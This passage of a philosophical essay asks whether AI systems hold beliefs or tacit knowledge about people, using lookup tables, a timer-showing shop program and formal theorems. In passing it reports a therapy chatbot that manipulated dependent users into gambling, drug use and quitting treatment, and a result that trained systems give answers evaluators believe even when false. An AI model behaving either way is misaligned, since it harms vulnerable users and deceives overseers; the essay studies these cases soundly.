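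If two rules sometimes give different answers, we can test a network on the cases where they do. Budding imagines a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs and might rely on either ears or pupils. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and a cat's slitted pupils would separate the two rules, but it would only show which one the behaviour fits. To test for guidance in Quine's sense, we would change the network's stated rule and see whether its behaviour follows, as in the imagined experiment with stamp collectors. The therapy chatbot's behaviour already counts against guidance, since it broke the chatbot's own stated rule about drug use.

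But Quine's standard seems too strict for knowledge of people. Many people can calm an angry friend without being able to state any rule for doing so, and we wouldn't conclude that they know nothing about anger.

### One cause behind many responses

Gareth Evans, another philosopher, proposed a less demanding standard in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981). He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine to make 100 sentences. Every sentence with the name *a* is about John, and every sentence with the predicate *F* says that someone is bald. Two speakers could both understand every sentence, even if one had learned all 100 separately and the other had learned the 20 words.

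According to Evans, the second speaker tacitly knows that *a* refers to John if a single state of the speaker explains their understanding of all ten sentences containing *a*. They don't have to be able to say so. We could find evidence of such a state in how people learn and forget. Someone who forgot what *a* meant would stop understanding all ten sentences at once, while the phrasebook learner could forget any one of them and still understand the rest.

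Martin Davies developed this idea for neural networks, and Budding applies it to language models. Davies requires a *causal common factor*, a single mechanism in the system that produces all the responses in a pattern. Changing that mechanism should alter all of those responses, whereas a change to a network that had memorised its answers would alter only one. Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this requirement, because they represent the same word slightly differently in different contexts, such as "coffee" in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing.

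Budding's main evidence is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They altered a few of a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change usually carried over to other ways of asking about the tower and mostly didn't affect unrelated facts. She considers this preliminary evidence of tacit knowledge. But she notes that the edits didn't always work this way, and that later researchers found edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well. So the experiment suggests that a common factor exists but doesn't reliably show where it is.

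Researchers could test the therapy chatbot in the same way, by altering one part of its network. If the chatbot then stops encouraging dependent users to gamble, take drugs and quit their treatment, but still treats other users as before, the three behaviours probably had a common cause. If only the advice about gambling changes, the chatbot may have learned each behaviour separately.

The second half of this test is essential because even the manipulative table's replies have a common cause, the search mechanism. Breaking that mechanism would alter every reply, so it corresponds to no particular fact about people. Block also describes a version of his machine that stores conversations as a branching tree. Each branch is a common cause of a sort, since cutting it removes every conversation that begins in a certain way. But the tree groups conversations by their opening words, so two users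 who reveal the same weakness in different words would be on different branches.

Tacit knowledge still falls short of belief. Wright (1986), who criticises Evans's account, discusses a rat that has learned to avoid a poisonous food. The rat's state may only make it avoid the food, whereas a person who believed the food was poisonous could also warn a friend or feed it to an enemy. If all the chatbot's encouragement had a common cause, that would be more than a list of tricks, but the cause might likewise serve only to win approval.

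### Patterns in a system's internal history

Dennett's criterion for real patterns doesn't seem, at first, to exclude the table. Listing the table's replies takes 10⁶³ bits, and a complete theory of human psychology, with the instruction to choose the most persuasive reply, would surely be far shorter. Judged by its outputs, then, the table displays a very strong pattern.

The philosopher Tyler Millhouse points out that programs with the same outputs may go through different internal states. For example, two programs may both put names in alphabetical order, one by swapping neighbouring names and the other by merging short lists. We could tell them apart from a record of every step. Millhouse observes that Dennett's view does not rule out looking for patterns in such a record.

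If a chatbot works out that a user is dependent, many different conversations should put it into similar states, and saying "it has classed this user as dependent" will shorten the description of what happens next. The lookup table only moves from one entry to another. Its entries, the user's messages and the search rule together explain every step, so mentioning dependence doesn't make the description any shorter.

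This result depends on treating the table's entries as given. If we also have to describe what those entries contain, a theory of psychology becomes useful again. Millhouse complains that Dennett doesn't say how rich a set of data must be before we can infer from its patterns what a system contains, and the table shows why that matters.

Millhouse's own proposal avoids some of this difficulty. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* explains that he thinks compressibility is not sufficient, because it leaves out interpretation. He asks how short a program could translate a system's physical states into the pattern we claim to find there. If one measurable state of the chatbot tracks the user's dependence, the program can be short. To translate the lookup table's position into "this user is dependent", the program would have to work out from the conversation whether the user is dependent,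 so most of the knowledge of psychology would be in the program rather than the table.

Looking at internal histories therefore preserves the idea that knowledge is a real pattern, without requiring Fodor's sentences in the head. But behaviour alone no longer decides whether a system has knowledge, since two systems that behave identically can now receive different verdicts, which is what Block set out to establish. Dennett may not object, because he had already accepted a condition on internal processing. An observer who can't open the system, however, can't examine its internal history. Shieber's argument might let that observer rule out a giant table, but the chatbot that targeted people who liked red wasn't a giant table, and it needed no knowledge of psychology to find them.

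## A sales program whose behaviour fits several beliefs

Block's table raised the question of whether a system that acts as if it understands people really does. Even if a system has beliefs, its behaviour may not show which beliefs it has.

Imagine an online shop with a program that chooses which page each visitor sees. At night it always shows a page with a countdown timer warning that an offer is about to end, and by day it always shows a plain page. The program's only input is the clock.

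The natural interpretation is that the program wants sales and believes that the timer raises the share of night visitors who buy from 8% to 12%, but lowers the share of day visitors who buy from 6% to 5%. If it is right and half the visitors come at night, showing the timer only at night will lead 9% of all visitors to buy, compared with 8.5% if everyone sees it, 7% if nobody does, and 6.5% if only day visitors do.

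But a program that wants to prevent sales would choose the same pages if it wrongly believed they discourage people from buying. A third program might just want to show timers at night and plain pages by day. It would need to know the time, but it wouldn't need any beliefs about people.

| What the program wants | Night purchases it expects | Day purchases it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 12% with timer, 8% without | 5% with timer, 6% without |
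| No sales | 8% with timer, 12% without | 6% with timer, 5% without |
| Timers at night only | no belief | no belief |

This is an example of underdetermination, where the same behaviour fits several combinations of beliefs and goals. Many more combinations than these three would fit. A program that wants sales would show the same pages if it expected 50% of night visitors to buy with the timer and 2% without.

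### A reading for every system

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this problem. It shows that every system can be interpreted as doing the best it can for some goal, given some beliefs, though the interpretation may be trivial. It also shows that a policy is uniquely optimal under some interpretation exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it leaves nothing to chance.

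A reading is a *teleo-environment*, an imaginary world that responds to each of the system's actions with a sensory input. At every step it also records whether success has occurred, but the system can't see this record. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a better chance of at least one success. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one, since it represents what the system believes as well as what it wants.

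For the shop program, the imaginary world could send one visitor and record success if the visitor buys. It would send only one because, with an endless supply of visitors, a sale would eventually be certain whatever the program did, so every policy would be optimal. For the program that wants to prevent sales, success would be a visitor who leaves without buying, and the purchase rates would be reversed. Belief and goal therefore have to be ascribed together, and McGregor and colleagues say there is no easy way to separate them.

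In a world where success never occurs, called "doom", all policies are equally good, including one that picks pages by tossing a coin. We can therefore interpret any system as believing that nothing it does will help.

The proof about deterministic policies requires a world in which only one policy is optimal. The companion paper, McGregor, timorl and Virgo's *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), constructs such a world for any deterministic policy. At each step, the system has a 3/4 chance of success as long as it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. After a single departure, it can no longer succeed. A system that never departs is certain to succeed eventually. One whose first page is wrong has a 1/4 chance of never succeeding, and one that first goes wrong on its third page has a 1/64 chance. Every departure lowers the chance of success, so only the prescribed policy is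 optimal. On this reading, the shop program believes that it will lose any further chance of success unless it shows exactly the pages it does show.

A policy that relies on chance can't be the only best one. Suppose a program has one visitor and, if the visitor comes at night, tosses a coin to decide whether to show the timer. Its chance of success is the average of those of two deterministic programs, one that would show the timer at night and one that wouldn't. At least one of those must do as well as the program that tosses a coin.

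This argument can fail for systems with limited memory. McGregor and colleagues adapt a well-known puzzle about a driver who needs to take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember whether any exits have gone by. A driver who always exits will take the first one, and a driver who never exits will miss the second. Tossing a coin at each exit works one time in four, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

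McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". The only telltale feature they find in the behaviour of systems that pursue goals is that it is deterministic. Later observations don't rule out an interpretation either. If a policy is optimal for one teleo-environment, then after each observation it is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, but it also assumes that the system hasn't yet succeeded. This is because only the first success counts, so the remaining actions matter only if there hasn't been one already.

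They don't claim that all these readings are equally good. They doubt it is ever useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does, and they admit that their framework provides no way to rank the readings. Dennett's theory ranks them by how well and how briefly they predict. The theorem therefore doesn't refute his theory, but it shows that an interpretation can fit everything a system does without giving us any information about the system.

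### Telling agents from devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg had earlier proposed a test for whether a system is an agent, in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by a goal it pursues. The test gives each description a starting probability, calculates how likely the observed behaviour would be under each, and combines these figures by Bayes' rule. They demonstrated the test on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

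Suppose we apply the test to the shop program, starting with even odds that it is an agent or a device. Four possible rules could connect the time of day with the choice of page. If the program is a device and all four are equally likely, the observed behaviour had a 25% chance. If it is an agent that wants sales and knows the timer's real effects, the behaviour was certain, and the probability that the program is an agent rises to 80%. But if an agent might be wrong about the timer, with all four patterns of belief equally likely, the behaviour again had a 25% chance, and the probability stays at 50%. Watching for another thousand nights would not change these probabilities, because the remaining descriptions all predict the same pages.

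The result therefore depends on what we assume about agents. McGregor and colleagues object that the test needs well-defined classes of agents and non-agents from the start, and their theorem casts doubt on whether behaviour can separate the two even in principle. The test can still be useful when we have good reason to think that any agent would know its surroundings, as on a small grid, but that reason has to come from something other than the behaviour.

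### Simple explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't find the right explanation of behaviour by choosing the simplest one. They divide an explanation into a reward, which represents the system's preferences, and a planner, which turns a reward into a policy. They allow the planner to be a poor one because they were thinking of people, who often act against their own interests.

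The shop program might have a reward for sales and a planner that chooses the best page. It might instead have a penalty for sales and a planner that chooses the worst page by that standard. In that case, unlike the saboteur in the table, it would have true beliefs about the timer but use them to work against its own reward. Or it might have no reward and a planner that follows the rule about the clock.

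The perverse explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, because it only adds two minus signs. The explanation without a reward may be simpler than both, since it doesn't involve purchase rates. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate explanations like these are always close to the simplest possible, so we can't identify what a system wants by favouring simple explanations. They conclude that we need extra assumptions that we can't get from observing behaviour, for example about what counts as a mistake.

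The same difficulty affects Dennett's way of counting bits. The shop program is like the hand-written program in the choice-engineering contest, since its rule already describes everything it does and mentioning sales would not make the description shorter. A program with thousands of different tactics might satisfy Bennett's unity condition, and then describing it as wanting sales could be much shorter than listing the tactics. But describing it as hating sales and being wrong about all its tactics would take only slightly longer. Compression can therefore give us a good reason to ascribe some goal, but only a weak reason to prefer that goal to its opposite.

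### What success and training can settle

An obvious objection is that the saboteur would have to be extraordinarily incompetent. If the shop's records confirm that the timer raises night purchases from 8% to 12% and lowers day purchases from 6% to 5%, then showing it only at night produces the most sales, and a program trying to prevent sales would have chosen exactly that policy. Dennett's procedure starts by attributing to a system the beliefs it ought to have, and if the program's beliefs about the timer are true, its behaviour is that of a program trying to sell.

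This is a good reason to reject the saboteur, but not the third program, which succeeds every time if its only goal is to show timers at night. We also can't infer from success what purchase rates a seller expects, because it can succeed with any estimates that rank the right page higher.

The program's history may help identify its goal, though training can leave the goal open too. If the developers tried many rules and kept the one that sold most, it is natural to say that the program's goal is sales. But Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous if two different goals would make the same policies optimal in it, and they show that this can happen. For example, suppose developers train a system to say whether pieces of code are correct, using an engineer's labels that are never wrong. The system might learn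 to predict whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both would earn full marks in training, but they would give different answers about code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favour one equally capable system over another, and two goals fit the training environment equally well but diverge elsewhere, the method may produce a system that pursues the wrong goal. In the shop, "make sales" and "show timers at night" call for the same pages as long as customers keep their habits. Choosing the program that sells most therefore doesn't show the developers which goal it has. They could wait for night visitors to get tired of timers and see whether the program stops showing them. But if it carried on, it might want timers for their own sake, or it might want sales and have out-of-date beliefs.

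The training settles more when evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn to predict. According to Friedl and colleagues, every system that performs as well as possible in such training will give the answers that the evaluators believe, even when those answers are false. The theorem covers only perfect performers, and no real model is perfect. Still, it means that fallible evaluators give their highest scores to systems whose answers depend on how those evaluators think.

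### Offering the program a bonus

A more direct way to find out what a system believes is to change what it stands to gain. Suppose the shop program could take account of payments, valued them in proportion to their size, and valued each sale at £100. If it wants sales, it expects £12 on average from showing a night visitor the timer and £8 from showing the plain page. It will switch to the plain page at night if the shop offers it a bonus of more than £4, or 4% of a sale's value, for doing so. By day, it will switch to the timer for a bonus of more than £1.

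These offers show the difference between the two purchase rates but not the rates themselves. A program that expected 52% of night visitors to buy with the timer and 48% without would also switch at £4. To find the rates, the shop can offer the program a fee for turning a night visitor away. The program will accept only if the fee exceeds £12, which gives a rate of 12% with the timer and, after subtracting the 4 points, 8% without.

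The program that merely likes timers might also want £4 to give one up. But if the shop makes each sale worth £200, the seller will want £8, while the program that likes timers will still accept £4. The saboteur is harder to distinguish from the seller. If each sale costs it £100, it expects to lose £8 with the timer and £12 with the plain page, so it will also want £4 to switch. That amount also doubles when the value of a sale doubles.

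The offer to turn visitors away seems to count against the saboteur explanation, but not conclusively. A program that wants to prevent sales should turn people away for nothing, while the seller demands £12. But a saboteur that expects 20% of the people it turns away to buy anyway would also want more than £12, because it would expect to lose £20 by turning someone away and only £8 by showing the timer. We can always keep the saboteur explanation this way, but each time we must credit the program with another false belief that nothing else supports. At some point this becomes unreasonable, although the behaviour never strictly rules out a saboteur.

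None of this would work on the actual shop program, whose only input is the clock, so no offer could change what it does. The developers could train a new program for each bonus, but that would show what the training process can discover about customers. To learn what a single program has discovered, they need one that can take on new goals or incentives without further training.

### Predictions inside an agent with many goals

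*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is competent at enough different goals, anyone who can give it goals and watch its choices can work out how its environment responds to its actions. Researchers already knew how to work out a good policy from a goal and a model of the world, and how to infer a goal from a policy and a model. The theorem covers the remaining case, inferring the model from the policy and the goals.

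The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, and that the agent can observe all of them and get from any one to any other. The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their outcomes don't change over time. It receives a goal as an input and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can require a sequence of sub-goals, and it can also offer alternatives, only one of which the agent has to achieve. On every goal with up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, its chance of success is at least 90% of an ideal agent's.

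The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a more general version of the shop program will show the timer to 100 night visitors. Before it does, it can press one button to bet that at most *k* of them will buy, or another to bet that more than *k* will. If 12% of such visitors buy, a perfectly competent program will bet on "more than 11" when *k* is 11 and on "at most 12" when *k* is 12. We can infer the purchase rate from where the program switches bets, even if it never states a number and has no separate part that predicts purchases.

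Let P be the real probability of some result of an action, and P̂ the estimate that we get from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the purchase rate is 12% and δ is 0.1, we can estimate the rate to within 4.8 percentage points from an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals. That error is too large to tell 12% from 8%. With 1,001 sub-goals the error is at most 1.5 points, which is small enough. To estimate the daytime rate of 6% to within half a point, we would need an agent that can handle more than 5,000 sub-goals. The bound allows large relative errors for rare events, so an imperfect agent may know very little about them.

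These are guarantees for the worst case. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee useless, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The result also holds for agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half. Above that, an agent could toss a coin for every bet and still meet the standard, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also holds when the agent can't observe everything, which matters because a shop can't observe its visitors' moods. Cifuentes explains that this second extension depends on defining goals by what really happens,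 so an agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

The theorem avoids the saboteur problem because it assumes that we already know the agent's goals and that the agent really achieves them, so the probabilities we extract are close to the true ones. If we assume only that the agent does nearly as well as possible by its own estimate, the same method gives us the probabilities it believes in, which may be false.

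The theorem doesn't apply to a system with a single goal. The shop program has only one, so we can't offer it a series of bets and see where its choice changes. Its goal is also immediate, since it concerns only whether the current visitor buys. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that pursue only next-step goals need no model of the world, even if they are perfect at all of them. We can't infer anything about an individual probability from such agents' choices. Similarly, the shop program's showing the timer at night suggests at most that one rate is higher than the other, and either rate alone could be almost anything.

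The theorem also doesn't apply to the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained to steer people towards one square, although we know that it relied on a model of people because the researchers built it that way. A chatbot that could lead its users through long sequences of steps towards almost any result would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. If people are part of its environment, it couldn't be that competent without a lot of information about how they respond.

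It is less clear that having this information amounts to knowledge. Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. In this sense, a model may be something that only a patient outsider can extract, although the extracted model can be used for other goals.

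Under a looser definition, almost anything would count as a model. An influential 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that the controller's policy must be deterministic. By that standard, a controller that did the same thing in every situation would count as a model, and so would the shop program if it showed everybody the timer.

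### Acting as though one had observed something

Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) take a different approach in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, which defines belief in order to define deception by AI systems. Under their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition is false. This criterion is behaviourist, but it compares what the agent does with what it would do if it had more information.

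One proposition the program might believe is that the timer makes night visitors more likely to buy. If the program wants sales, it would show the timer at night after observing that this is true and the plain page after observing that it is false. It shows the timer, so it believes the proposition. The saboteur would do the opposite, so by showing the timer it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is false, and therefore believes it is false. The program that just likes timers would show one whatever it observed, so it has no belief on the matter.

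These are the right answers for all three programs, but we had to know each program's goal to reach them. The definition determines a program's beliefs only once we have settled on a goal, so it doesn't remove the underdetermination. The real program poses a further difficulty because it can't observe anything except the time. To apply the definition, we have to imagine a version that receives the extra information, and how that version would respond depends on how we suppose the developers would have built or trained it.

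The definition also treats belief as all or nothing. Suppose a program that wants sales thinks there is a 70% chance that the timer raises night purchases by 4 points and a 30% chance that it lowers them by 4 points, so it expects an average gain of 1.6 points. If the bonus for a plain page is 1% of a sale's value, the program will show the timer, as it would if it had observed that timers work. If the bonus is 2%, it will show the plain page, as it would if it had observed that they don't. The definition therefore implies that the program with the larger bonus believes timers don't work, even though it still thinks they probably do.

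Friedl and colleagues, who include Ward, avoid this by representing an agent's beliefs as a model that assigns probabilities. An honest answer is then the one the agent's model makes most probable, so whichever bonus is on offer, the program should say that timers work. But an observer would have to know the program's model to check the answer, and its choice of pages did not show which model it has.

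Ward and colleagues' definition is more helpful for separating beliefs about what people do from beliefs about why they do it. Suppose timers work at night because visitors are tired and impatient. A shopkeeper who knew this would remove the timer on learning that tonight's visitors were alert and in no hurry. A program that had learned only that timers increase sales at night would still show the timer, because it would have no reason to connect this news with its choice of page. It would therefore have a belief about purchases but none about impatience.
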